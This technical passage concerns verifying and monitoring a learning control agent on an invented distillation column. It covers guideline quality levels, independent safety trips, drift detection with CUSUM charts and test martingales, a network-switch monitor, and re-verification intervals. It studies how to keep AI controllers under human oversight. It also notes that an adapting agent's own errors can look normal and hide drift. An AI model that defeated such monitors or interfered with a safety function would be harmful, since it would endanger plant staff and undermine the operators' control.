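The council took its way of grading AI systems from the first edition of a general guideline by AIST, a Japanese national research institute. It divides quality into three layers. Quality in use is what the whole system should achieve for its users. For the column, that means steady running with less steam and no disturbance to the next unit. External quality is what the learned component has to deliver for this to happen, such as valve moves that keep the level within 5 points. Internal quality covers how people develop and operate the component, and has eight characteristics:

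- sufficiency of the requirements analysis
- coverage of distinct problem cases
- coverage of the datasets
- uniformity of the datasets
- correctness of the trained model
- stability of the trained model
- reliability of the underlying software
- maintainability of quality in use

The second edition of the general guideline, AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), has a ninth quality characteristic, the adequacy of the data. Like the plant guideline, it is voluntary, and an operator can add this characteristic without changing the other eight.

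Quality in use and external quality each have two sides, risk avoidance and performance. One of the council's worked examples, a Yokogawa system that predicts the thickness of pipe walls, shows the difference. Overestimating the thickness is a risk avoidance problem because a corroded pipe may stay in service, while underestimating it is a performance problem because the plant does unnecessary maintenance.

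The performance level is 0 if nobody has specified a performance indicator, 1 if the target is a best effort and 2 if it is mandatory. The council also applies level 2 to best-effort targets that are very demanding. The risk-avoidance level is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. It depends on the worst harm that a wrong output could cause and on whether a person stands between the output and the plant, as in this simplified version of the council's table:

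| Worst harm from a wrong output | Output acts directly | A person confirms the output | Output only informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury needing medical attention, or direct damage of 10 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or direct damage below 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
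| The same, if the people at risk can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Full assessment" means a study under the functional safety standards that assigns a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependably a safety function must work. At SIL 1, the lowest, a function that rarely has to act may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. The council bars learned components from any function at SIL 2 or above. A component with SIL 1 gets risk-avoidance level 1, but reaching level 1 does not by itself qualify a component for SIL 1. A filter that limits the component's commands can lower a level of 0.2 or 0.1 by one step if engineers designed the filter using functional safety methods and it runs all the time.

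The column's agent moves valves directly, and overfilling a column with flammable liquid belongs in the top row. But the council lets the operator take an independent trip into account when judging severity, if functional safety methods have shown that the trip is reliable. If the trip rules out injury and direct damage, the agent falls to level 0. The operator may still choose a higher level because of indirect losses such as lost production.

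These levels determine how much the developers have to do. Internal quality has levels 1 to 3, and the more demanding of the two external levels decides which one applies. Risk avoidance at 0.1 or performance at 1 requires internal level 1, risk avoidance at 0.2 or performance at 2 requires level 2, and risk avoidance at 1 requires level 3. The column's agent has a mandatory limit of 5 points, which puts it at performance level 2. It therefore needs internal level 2, which includes regression tests before an offline update, even though it is at safety level 0.

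The scheme fits some learning control agents poorly. In the council's example of optimising operation, a person decides whether to use the suggested settings, so the example belongs in the right-hand column of the table. The guideline also doesn't cover written procedures, methods for managing change, or software that isn't machine learning. If an agent acts on rules and procedures in text files, the operator therefore has to add those files to the checks.

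### Checks during operation

The guideline has fourteen steps. The first ten lead from the purpose of the system to its acceptance, and the last four cover operation:

- In step 11, the system's quality assurance staff confirm quality in use, and field staff review the result.
- In step 12, the same quality assurance staff confirm the external quality of the learned component. The plant's system engineers, who set the required level, review the result.
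- In step 13, quality assurance staff for machine learning confirm internal quality, especially whether the arrangements for maintaining quality still work.
- In step 14, developers update the component if the earlier checks call for it. The updated system then goes back to step 9, testing.

Checking the whole system first and then its parts helps to locate a fault. If the draw-off valve on the column sticks, the level will wander and step 11 will fail. Step 12 may then show that the agent's commands were right, so a maintenance crew can free the valve without retraining the agent.

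The Liaison Council wants developers to consider at the design stage how often to do this monitoring and what criteria to use, but it gives no standard interval. For the column, the operator would have to decide before start-up how often to carry out steps 11 to 13 and which results would lead to step 14. Every update requires a return to testing, even one that corrects an obvious mistake.

### Why the trip should carry the safety claim

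The column's low safety level depends on its trip. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make the general case for this arrangement. They think researchers concentrate too much on making AI systems safe, as opposed to using them safely. Testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that safety functions need, a limit they trace to 1993 work on software. Stronger evidence requires some knowledge of the AI's inner workings, which restricts the kind of AI engineers can use. Checking every output against rules leaves them more choice, but the monitor will also reject good moves that its rules don't allow.

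They would therefore leave safety to a simple, conventional function, which engineers already know how to verify. If a plant already has such a function, the operator can add the AI alongside the old controller. In each control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the process and selects either the AI or the old controller to act next. To keep the original safety argument, the operator must show that neither the AI nor the monitor can affect the safety function.

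Because the argument treats the AI as a black box, it does not depend on which version is running. When engineers retrain the column's agent, they don't have to prove again that the trip will cut the feed, so they have more time to test how well the new version holds the level.

### Where a trip is not enough

An agent can put more demands on the trip, and every extra demand is another chance for the trip to fail. Winther and Fredriksen accept that unexpected behaviour will probably trigger the safety function, but regard this as a reliability problem that needs less rigorous evidence. That is fair for a single demand where the trip works and the plant loses some production, but too lenient when extra demands accumulate over many years.

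Their design offers a remedy, since the monitor can hand control to the old controller before the level reaches the trip point. But if the operator relies on this to limit demands on the trip, the monitor becomes part of the safety argument and needs verification too. The operator should therefore claim that the trip works and that the agent, with its monitor and fallback controller, does not cause more demands than the designers assumed.

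If the agent and the trip share a sensor, a single fault can defeat both. Suppose they read the same level gauge, and it sticks at 50. The column keeps filling, but the agent receives a steady reading and the trip does not activate. A check only for interference would miss this problem because the agent has not interfered with the trip. Winther and Fredriksen assume that the safety function is adequately independent of the control system, and a shared gauge breaks that assumption.

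Two separate gauges can have the same weakness if they work on the same principle. Many gauges infer the level from the pressure of the liquid, so a new feedstock that is lighter than the liquid used for calibration could make both gauges read low. The baseline file should list everything that the agent, the monitor and the trip share, including sensors, pipe connections, power supplies and valves. The case for an independent trip still holds, but the operator has to show that the trip is independent.

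The most serious limitation is that some harms have no trip to prevent them. On the column, a low level can starve the pump that draws liquid from the bottom, and the high-level trip does not prevent this. The operator could add a low-level trip or rely on the monitor and the old controller. Winther and Fredriksen consider the second option viable in many plants without an independent safety function, but they would require evidence that the monitor detects trouble and hands over in time, that the old controller can avoid the unsafe state from there, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Whether this option works depends on how fast the process moves. A level that falls over several minutes leaves time to switch, but a pressure surge may not.

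Hess and colleagues favour safety filters, which monitor the system's state and intervene only when necessary to keep it within a provably safe set. The proof normally depends on the accuracy of the plant model, so fouling or a new feedstock can weaken it as well. Neither method helps much if the harm is an unsteady flow that disrupts the next unit, or months of wasted steam, because there may be no single unsafe state to avoid. For those harms, the operator has to rely on evidence about the agent itself, and needs new evidence for each version.

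### The file for the column

The table fills in the file for the invented column, and the additional figures are invented too.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Feed of 80 to 120 tonnes an hour; one named feedstock; normal running only; fallback controller takes over outside these limits |
| Assumptions | Clean reboiler; accurate level gauge; trip has its own sensor of a different type; no more than one demand on the trip in ten years |
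| Baseline version | Version 1.0, with weights, input processing, valve limits, training data, simulator and checksums |
| Regression test set | Steady and changing feeds at 80, 100 and 120 tonnes an hour; recovery from a high level at 118; fouled reboiler; stuck gauge |
| Thresholds | Failure if the level is more than 5 points from target; warning at 4; new version may use at most 2% more steam per tonne than the baseline version |
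| Triggers | New version; work on the reboiler, valves or gauge; any demand on the trip; two warnings in a week |
| Roles | Process engineer keeps the file; control engineer trains; a second engineer tests; plant manager approves; shift supervisor can switch the agent off |
| Rollback | Fallback controller takes over at the next control step; baseline version returns within an hour; staff try both at low and high feed before start-up |
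| Harms without a trip | Low level at the pump; unsteady flow to the next unit; wasted steam |

Some of these entries are hard to reconstruct later. Engineers should measure how much heat the reboiler transfers before it begins to foul. They should also record how well the old controller holds the level and how much steam it uses across the feed range. The plant will produce very little data on the old controller after the agent takes over, so without these records nobody will be able to show how much the agent has improved on it.

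## Monitoring the agent between formal checks

With a baseline file, engineers can compare how the column runs today with how it ran at approval. The next formal re-verification may be months away, so they need to make this comparison more often, using data the plant already produces. Choosing what to compare is harder than it looks, because everyone in the control room watches the level, which the agent's main job is to keep constant.

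### How feedback hides a decaying agent

A feedback controller deals with a problem by moving its valves until the measurement returns to target. When deposits build up in the column's reboiler, the agent opens the steam valve further and the level hardly changes. Only the valve position and the steam bill show that something is wrong. At a steady feed of 100 tonnes an hour, the records might look like this (the figures are invented):

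| Measurement | At approval | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the level | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Largest distance from target | 2.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Average opening of the steam valve | 62% | 81% |
| Total valve movement per hour | 40 points | 95 points |
| Steam per tonne of feed | 100 kg | 104 kg |

The steam valve's reserve has fallen from 38 points of travel to 19, so the column may no longer cope with a feed of 118 tonnes. An engineer who looks only at the first two rows would miss this. The extra valve movement is a separate warning that the agent may be overcorrecting in both directions or that a valve may have started to stick.

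### Four groups of signals

Control performance includes how far the level strays, how quickly it settles after a disturbance, how far the valves travel and how much steam the column uses. Engineers should group the records by feed and season, or correct for both with a model, because steam use per tonne at a feed of 85 tonnes in July is a poor guide to steam use at 115 tonnes in January. Even then, the figures cover only the conditions in which the plant has run.

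Margin to constraints is the distance between the plant's present state and its limits, such as 5 points for the level or 100% for the steam valve. An average margin is nearly useless because the harm happens in the worst few minutes, so engineers should record the smallest margin each day and the time spent close to a limit. A shrinking margin is ambiguous for an agent with economic goals, since the cheapest way to run a plant is often right at a limit. If steam use fell as the margin shrank, the agent may be optimising well, but if steam use rose, something is probably wrong. Gauge errors also distort the margin. For example, a level gauge that reads 3 points low makes the margin at the top look 3 points larger than it is.

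Interventions are operator overrides, switches to the fallback controller, commands blocked by a filter and demands on the trip. Operators often notice trouble before it shows on any chart, so a rise in overrides deserves attention. But engineers need to divide the count by the hours that the agent was in control, separately for easy and difficult conditions. If operators switch the agent off whenever the feed becomes unsteady, its spotless record will cover only steady conditions.

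A low override count can also mean that nobody is paying attention. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, would reject a bank's claim about how autonomously its agent works if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. Similarly, a control-room supervisor who approves every suggestion within two seconds records no overrides but isn't supervising the agent. A count of refused commands can be misleading too. In Joo and Kim's air-handling trials, an agent sent no commands for more than three hours, and a count of refusals would have made those hours look faultless.

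Demands on the trip are too rare to serve as an early warning. Even if a worse version of the agent raised the rate from one in ten years to one a year, a given year would still have a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of passing without a demand. Engineers should also count milder events, such as each time the level goes more than 4 points from target.

Engineers detect drift in the inputs by comparing the feed's rate, composition and temperature, the steam supply pressure and the weather with the data used to approve the agent. They should track these outside influences separately from measurements that the agent affects, which may shift with every new version. Checking each input separately can miss a new combination of familiar values, such as a high feed rate on a very cold day. More seriously, the plant's response can change while the inputs stay the same, as it does when the reboiler fouls.

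Engineers can watch that response directly with a frozen process model, a model of the column that they fit at approval and then leave unchanged. It predicts the level and steam use from the live feed and valve positions. If its errors grow, the plant or its instruments have changed, even if the agent has compensated.

### The Harris index

Control engineers have a standard measure of how tightly a loop holds its target. The chemical engineer Thomas Harris proposed it in 1989:

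$$\eta=\frac{\sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{actual}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\min}$ is the lowest output variance that any feedback controller could achieve, and $\sigma^2_{\text{actual}}$ is the output variance measured at the plant. The index is 1 when no feedback controller could reduce the variance further, and near 0 when a better controller could reduce it greatly.

The lowest variance is above zero because valves take time to have an effect. Suppose engineers read the level once a minute and a valve move first affects it two readings later. Whatever the agent does, a disturbance that arrives now will affect the present reading and the next one. Suppose also that a typical disturbance is 0.5 points and that 70% of it remains at each following reading. The unavoidable variance is

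$$\sigma^2_{\min}=0.5^2\,(1+0.7^2)\approx 0.37$$

and the actual variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{actual}}=0.5^2\,(1+0.7^2+0.7^4+\dots)=\frac{0.25}{1-0.49}\approx 0.49 .$$

The index is therefore 0.37/0.49, or about 0.76. If the actual variance later rises to 0.75 while the disturbances and the delay stay the same, the index falls to about 0.50. Engineers can estimate the index from ordinary operating data without disturbing the plant, if they know the delay.

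The index is easy to misread for the column's agent. The variance of 0.49 is the square of the 0.7 points in the table above, which did not change over the year. If the disturbances and the delay also stayed the same, the index would be 0.76 both at approval and a year later, even though half the spare steam capacity was gone. The index can also fall when the plant as a whole runs better, for example if the agent learns to let the level float a little so that the draw-off stays steady for the next unit. A controller with an index of 1 might move the valves too violently to be acceptable.

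The index leaves out the price of steam, the wear on the valves and every limit. It also treats the loop as roughly linear and unchanging, which may be a poor description of a learned policy. It is probably still worth calculating for the column, alongside other measures. To monitor economic performance, engineers can calculate the agent's training cost $\phi_t$ from plant data and compare it with its value at approval for similar feeds. They should also track the level and steam parts of that cost separately, since a fall in one can hide a rise in the other.

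### Detecting a small, lasting shift

An increase from 100 to 104 kg of steam per tonne is hard to see on a chart if the hourly figure normally varies by 4 kg anyway. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become noticeable. For readings $x_t$ with a normal mean of $\mu$, it computes

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum drift back towards zero while nothing has changed. Engineers usually set it to half the shift that they want to detect quickly, as the online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends.

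For the column's steam use, $\mu$ is 100 kg and the standard deviation is 4 kg. With $k$ set to half a standard deviation (2 kg), readings of 103, 106, 101 and 105 kg give sums of 1, 5, 4 and 7 kg. No single reading is remarkable. If the true mean has risen to 104 kg, the sum grows by about 2 kg an hour and passes $h$, set to five standard deviations (20 kg), after roughly ten hours.

SAS, the statistics software company, publishes tables of how long such charts take on average to raise an alarm. The following figures are for a single sum, which detects only increases:

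| True shift, in standard deviations | Samples to an alarm, $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ | Samples to an alarm, $k=0.25$ and $h=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 931 | 2,072 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 37 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

To detect decreases as well, engineers run a second sum in the other direction. Together, the two sums give a false alarm about every 465 samples and detect a change of one standard deviation in about 10. With hourly data, false alarms come about every 19 days and detection takes about ten hours. With minute data, detection takes about ten minutes, but false alarms come just under 8 hours apart, or about once a shift. Using a single sum doubles the time between false alarms to about 39 days with hourly data and 15.5 hours with minute data.

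Fouling develops slowly, so the setting in the right-hand column may suit it better. That setting detects a shift of half a standard deviation slightly sooner and gives fewer than half as many false alarms, but it takes longer to detect a large shift. All of these numbers are averages. Even when false alarms are 19 days apart on average, there is roughly a 30% chance of one in any given week.

### Why plant data break these figures

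SAS's figures apply to independent, normally distributed readings with a known mean. Even if the other conditions hold, but the engineers underestimated the mean at approval by a quarter of a standard deviation, the single sum gives a false alarm every 142 samples rather than every 931.

The bigger problem is autocorrelation. The column's steam use in one minute is close to its value a minute earlier, because liquid and heat take time to move. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, cite many earlier studies in which charts designed for independent data led to seriously misleading conclusions when used on autocorrelated data.

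A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose steam use takes a new random value every ten minutes and stays constant in between. A chart of minute data then counts each value ten times. If a value is more than one standard deviation above the mean, each count adds more than half a standard deviation to the sum. Ten counts add more than five, which is enough for an alarm. About 16% of normally distributed values are that high, so the single sum gives a false alarm every 63 minutes or less on average, compared with every 15.5 hours for independent readings. With both sums, the average interval is at most 32 minutes.

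Engineers can reduce the problem by charting fewer readings, such as one every hour or two, but this slows detection. They can also predict each reading from the previous one and chart only the prediction errors. According to Polunchenko and Raghavan, these errors are exactly independent if each reading depends only on the one before and the correlation is known and constant.

Filtering restores the correct false-alarm rate, but it can make detection much slower. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, a lasting increase of one standard deviation in steam use shifts the prediction errors by only about 0.23 of their own standard deviation. According to the table above, the chart then needs more than 142 samples to detect the increase, instead of about 10. The correlation may also change as the plant ages, for example when a valve begins to stick.

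If engineers don't know the form of the correlation, they can find the limit $h$ by trial. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses a block bootstrap, which builds artificial records by resampling whole blocks of normal data to keep neighbouring readings together. The procedure adjusts the limit until false alarms on these records are as rare as the user wants. For the column, the blocks would have to come from the period just after approval and be longer than the usual swings in steam use, so a few weeks of data may not be enough.

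### Test martingales

A CUSUM chart that runs long enough is certain to give a false alarm. A test martingale can limit the chance of ever giving one, however often people check it. *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes the method as a game in which a player bets on a series of p-values against the claim that nothing has changed, and rejects the claim once her capital has grown large enough.

On the column, the monitor could first turn each hour into a score, such as the size of the frozen process model's error. It then ranks the new score against all earlier ones to get a p-value $p_t$, which is roughly the share of scores at least as large as the new one. If conditions are unchanged, $p_t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The player starts with a capital of 1 and might multiply it each time by

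$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p_t}} .$$

The multiplier averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the game is fair. An unusually large error with $p=0.04$ multiplies the capital by 2.5, and an ordinary one with $p=0.64$ multiplies it by 0.625. Four errors in a row with $p=0.04$ raise the capital from 1 to about 39. If nothing has changed, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality. With $\alpha=0.05$, the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20.

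The weakness is that the player usually loses money while nothing is happening. With this particular bet, a typical capital after 100 quiet hours is about four billionths, and after a real change the player must win back the loss before an alarm can occur. Milder bets lose more slowly, and engineers can restart the game every month, but the 5% limit then applies to each month separately. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) is part of current research on martingales for detecting changes whose date is unknown.

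Engineers can also bet against a claim about safety or performance instead of a claim that nothing has changed. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests whether the expected risk at each step, given everything observed so far, stays within a set limit. For the column, the risk might be the chance that the level goes more than 4 points from target in the next hour. This suits an operator better in some ways, since a harmless change in the weather need not cause an alarm. But the limit applies at every step, so an upset with several bad hours in a row can exceed it even if the yearly average is acceptable.

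The ranking method depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. Independent readings from an unchanged process satisfy this condition, but readings from a process with a daily cycle or slow swings do not, because their high scores come in clusters.

### When the agent adapts to the change

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested what happens when a system learns from its errors and monitors the same errors with a test martingale. To three frozen models that forecast 96 steps ahead, they added an adapter that corrects the forecasts as new data arrive. The data covered electricity, road traffic, weather and similar series but not plant control, though the results are directly relevant to learning agents.

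Successive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their scores are based on nearly the same data. In a simulation with no real change, the martingale crossed its alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh data, which agrees with Ville's inequality. With overlapping data, it crossed in 58 or 59. Plant staff can create the same overlap by accident if a dashboard recalculates an hourly average every minute, because each average shares 59 of its 60 readings with the previous one.

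On the real data, the martingale crossed its alarm level in all 180 runs, including those of an adapter whose noise estimate the team held fixed. It also crossed in all 45 runs on the frozen models' own errors, so much of the problem lay in the data. Using only every 96th score cut the share of crossings from more than 60% to less than 5%, but Han and colleagues say this doesn't restore the guarantee for a system that is learning.

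Han and colleagues' other result matters more for re-verification. When they introduced a lasting change, the adapter adjusted to it within one forecast length, and its errors looked normal again. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual value for at least 2,000 steps. They monitored both with an e-detector, a relative of the test martingale designed to keep the average interval between false alarms above a set minimum. Within 960 steps, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none on the adapter's. Over a longer period, a version that scored every 96th forecast detected the change in 43 of 45 runs, but also raised false alarms in 8 of 45 runs without a change.

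This strongly supports keeping a frozen process model alongside any agent that learns, because the agent's own errors can return to normal while the plant has moved far from the approved conditions. This does not mean the frozen model should control the plant. In these experiments, the adapter's forecasts were worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons under realistic feedback, but another published adapter that Han and colleagues tried did better. An agent that retrains also needs monitors on its learning process, which belong in the section on retraining.

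The experiments also give a reason to let people decide how to respond to an alarm. Under an idealised feedback schedule, the monitor's automatic response made the forecasts diverge in 60 of 450 runs. When the team removed the part of the response that reset the adapter's uncertainty, the forecasts diverged in only 1 run.

### Checking the process inside a network switch

A monitor that runs on the agent's own computer may fail along with it. Kunze, Scheurenberg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing*, put their monitor, CIVIC, inside a network switch between the plant and the control computer. CIVIC reads sensor values and valve positions from the messages passing through and checks whether the process behaves as its model predicts. A switch can do this quickly and for many processes at once, but can perform only simple arithmetic.

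The team at RWTH Aachen University built a prototype of CIVIC on an Intel Tofino switch for a small water treatment plant in its laboratory. Model predictive control held the levels in three connected tanks with a pump and two valves. CIVIC stores the recent levels, subtracts the newest from the oldest to estimate how fast a tank is filling or draining, and looks up the result in a table of ranges for "normal", "warning" and "error". It does this only when the comparison is meaningful. For example, it checks for a clogged outlet pipe only when the tank holds more than 3 litres and the valve is at least 80% open.

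The researchers simulated the clog by closing a manual valve 30% for a warning and 55% for an error. They tuned the ranges by hand on five runs that began with 7.5 litres in the tank. On ten new runs with the same starting volume, CIVIC made no mistakes. When the tank started with 6.5 litres, which drains more slowly because the water pressure is lower, CIVIC still found all the error cases, but it labelled about 1% of the normal cases and 5% of the warning cases one level too severe. It also did well on a second fault, a weak pump, although it again labelled a few warnings as errors.

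These are good results for such a simple method, but the test was easy. Both faults were partial blockages of known size, and the researchers replayed recorded traffic through the switch instead of connecting it to the running plant. The prototype only labels messages and cannot stop the process.

On the column, a similar check could compare the steam valve's opening with the rate at which liquid boils off. That would catch fouling even while the agent holds the level. Its main weakness would be that it can run only in certain conditions. If a valid comparison requires a steady feed and a nearly open valve, weeks may pass without one. Engineers should therefore log how often each check runs, because a month without warnings might only mean that no checks ran. A switch also can't detect a stuck gauge that keeps sending a plausible value, unless another measurement contradicts it.

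### What makes live monitoring hard

Most of the practical obstacles to monitoring have little to do with statistics. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4), written for NIST, the US standards institute, collects them from three workshops and 87 papers. The report is mainly about generative AI and records what practitioners and researchers said without testing any monitor, but many of its points also apply to industrial plants.

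One difficulty in monitoring is setting baselines and thresholds. On the column, each approved version becomes the baseline for the next and may use up to 2% more steam than the last. After ten such increases, the column could be using 22% more steam than the first baseline. Engineers should plot the records from the first approval on the same chart as the latest ones so that they can see a slow decline across versions.

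Rao and colleagues also report that correct answers for checking a deployed system often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. A plant operator gets feedback sooner than most, because the level is available within seconds and a laboratory can measure the product's purity within hours. But nobody learns what the best valve move would have been, so a plant can measure whether the agent met its limits much more easily than how much steam it wasted.

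Logs are often scattered across systems. The column's level may be in one database, its trips in another and its repairs in a maintenance system, with clocks that differ by several minutes, so an engineer may be unable to tell whether an override came before or after an alarm. Slow changes only show in long records, but many plant databases compress old data by dropping small movements, which makes last year's valve movement look smaller than it was. The operator should store the signals for the baseline comparison uncompressed.

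How often to monitor is still an open question, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the column, it makes sense to match the frequency to how fast each problem develops. The level and the valve positions need automatic checks every few seconds, steam use suits an hourly chart, and a monthly comparison is probably enough for feed composition and the Harris index. Adding charts can also produce too many false alarms. Twenty independent pairs of hourly CUSUM sums would together give one nearly every day, and operators would soon stop looking at the charts.

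Some participants said it was unclear what to do with an anomaly once a monitor had found it. Every alarm on the column should go to a named person with a written next step, which could range from recalibrating a gauge to a full re-verification.

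## Deciding when to re-verify

A monitor's alarm is one reason to re-verify the agent, but some harmful changes never trigger one. If the feed stays between 90 and 105 tonnes an hour all year, no chart will show that the agent can no longer control the plant at 118. The operator therefore also needs rules that require re-verification on a set date or after certain changes, even without an alarm.

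### Dates and triggers

A calendar check can catch slow changes that nobody reported, such as fouling and valve wear, because a test at 118 tonnes will show their combined effect. When someone knows about a change, a check right after it can catch problems sooner. If engineers install new weights in February and wait for the annual check in December, the plant runs an untested version for ten months.

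Triggers work only if someone notices the change and realises that it matters to the agent. Fixed dates don't depend on this, but they have little to do with when problems begin. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) criticises retraining on fixed dates because it can come too early or too late. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) calls both fixed schedules and fixed drift thresholds brittle, because a setting that suits one period may react too often or too rarely in another. Both papers are about retraining, where an unnecessary update creates a new version that may be worse. An unnecessary check mostly takes up staff time, so fixed dates are easier to defend for re-verification.

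The operator should use both calendar and change triggers, and re-verify at whichever comes first. A check after a change should restart the calendar interval only if it covered everything the calendar check would have. Otherwise, a plant that replaces a valve every ten months could keep testing valves and never test the agent at high feed.

### What a long interval costs

Suppose that harmful changes that monitoring misses arise at a rate of $r$ a year, and that the operator checks the agent every $T$ years. A change can happen at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts for half an interval before the next check finds it. The share of time that the agent runs degraded is therefore about

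$$r\times\frac{T}{2}.$$

With $r=0.1$, or one such change every ten years, annual checks leave a long-run average of about 18 degraded days a year, and quarterly checks about 5. About nine years in ten pass without such a change, but when one occurs, an agent checked annually runs degraded for about six months.

Reliability engineers use the same reasoning for trips, which can fail unnoticed between tests. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* describes a component's probability of failure on demand as a function of its rate of dangerous undetected failures and its test interval. In the simplest case, the probability is half the product of that rate and the interval.

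The formula assumes that changes arrive at random at a steady rate and that $rT$ is small. For checks every four years, it gives 73 degraded days a year, while an exact calculation gives 64. The formula's figure is higher because a second harmful change can arrive when the agent is already degraded, and the formula then counts the same days twice.

It also assumes that every check finds every harmful change. If a check finds only half of them, a change lasts for one and a half intervals on average, and annual checks leave about 55 degraded days a year instead of 18. Better tests may therefore help more than a shorter interval.

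Finally, the formula assumes that the degraded period ends with the check. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model normally stays in service until its replacement is ready. If a new version takes a month to train and test, that adds about 3 degraded days a year at $r=0.1$, which is a larger share of the total with quarterly checks than with annual ones. On the column, the operator can avoid this by switching to the fallback controller as soon as the agent fails a check.

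At start-up, $r$ is a guess. Designers of safety systems similarly start from generic reliability data and can update the calculation as operating data from the plant accumulates, as Vatn explains in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) also presents methods for updating failure rates and optimising test intervals.

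A simple way to update the estimate for the agent is to treat the initial guess of 0.1 as one harmful change in ten years of imagined operation. If checks over the next three years find two changes that monitoring missed, the total is three changes in thirteen years, or $r\approx0.23$. To stay at 18 degraded days a year, the operator would have to shorten the interval between checks from a year to about five months.

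This estimate of $r$ will be rougher for an agent than for a trip. A plant can pool its experience with dozens of similar valves, but it may have only one agent, and a new version of that agent may have a different $r$. A poor check also makes $r$ look low, so a series of clean results from easy tests does not justify lengthening the interval.

Cost matters too. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best schedule for updates depends on the cost of updating, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. For re-verification, if one check costs $C$ and a full year of degraded running costs $L$, the yearly cost is

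$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{rTL}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{rL}}.$$

At $r=0.1$, if a check costs €20,000 and a degraded day costs €1,000, the best interval is about a year. If a degraded day costs €10,000, it is about four months. This calculation works for wasted steam and lost production. Where people could get hurt, the operator should first decide how much degraded running is tolerable and then choose an interval that meets that limit.

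### Using the turnaround

Many plants have good reasons to tie a check to the turnaround. Crews clean and replace equipment then, so the plant may change more in a few weeks than in the previous year. The people who know the equipment are on site, and they are already testing the safety systems. A white paper by the instrument maker Yokogawa describes periodic proof testing of safeguards as part of regular maintenance. As the feed rises after the restart, engineers can also observe the column at rates that may not recur for months.

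Turnarounds are often several years apart, though, and with four years between them the degraded time is more than two months a year. The column would need annual checks in between. Testing the agent shortly before the shutdown, when the reboiler is dirtiest, would also be useful, because a test on the clean column won't show how well the agent coped with fouling.

### What belongs on the trigger list

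The plant triggers in the table come from the maintenance items in the Liaison Council's checklist. The examples are invented.

| Group | Trigger | Example on the column | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Large repair | New tubes in the reboiler | Maintenance planner |
| Plant | Replaced or adjusted part | New draw-off valve | Maintenance crew |
| Plant | Ageing | Heat transfer below a recorded value | Process engineer |
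| Plant | New feed or product | A feed with more light material | Purchasing or planning staff |
| Plant | Changed equipment or operating procedure | A different order of steps after an upset | Shift supervisor |
| Plant | Neighbouring equipment removed or modified | Demolition of a tank that sheltered the column from wind | Project manager of another unit |
| Agent | New weights | Retraining on last year's data | Control engineer |
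| Agent | New or edited rule, case or procedure | An extra paragraph in a stored procedure | Whoever edits the file |
| Agent | New tool or data source | Access to laboratory results | IT staff |
| Agent | Supplier's forced change of language model | Withdrawal of the approved model | Contract manager |
| Use | New task | Running the column during start-up | Production manager |
| Use | Wider authority | Setting the feed rate as well as two valves | Production manager |
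| Use | Fewer operators | One person watching two units | Personnel planner |

Trigger lists fail because most of the people in the last column of the table don't work on the agent. The forms they already use, such as work orders and purchase requests, should include a question about whether the change affects the agent.

Removing neighbouring equipment is probably the easiest trigger to miss. The council warns that outside conditions such as sunlight and wind have a particularly large effect on learned components in chemical plants. If a crew demolishes the tank beside a column, the column may lose more heat on windy days and need more steam, even though nobody has changed the column itself.

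For systems that detect early signs of trouble, the council expects equipment to age according to its production load and wants checks scheduled accordingly. If the column's reboiler fouls faster at 115 tonnes an hour than at 85, the operator could set the interval between checks in tonnes processed, with a latest date for each check. The council also asks for a check after every large repair, but a check too soon afterwards may mislead. In its guidance on diagnosing worn equipment, the council tells developers not to collect data while the equipment is running in, and test results from that period would have the same problem.

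When equipment or operating procedures change, engineers should test the column's existing agent before retraining it. The existing agent may cope well with the change, and a retrained version would need its own tests. For systems that optimise operation, the council tells developers to update the model after every such change, but this goes too far for the column's agent.

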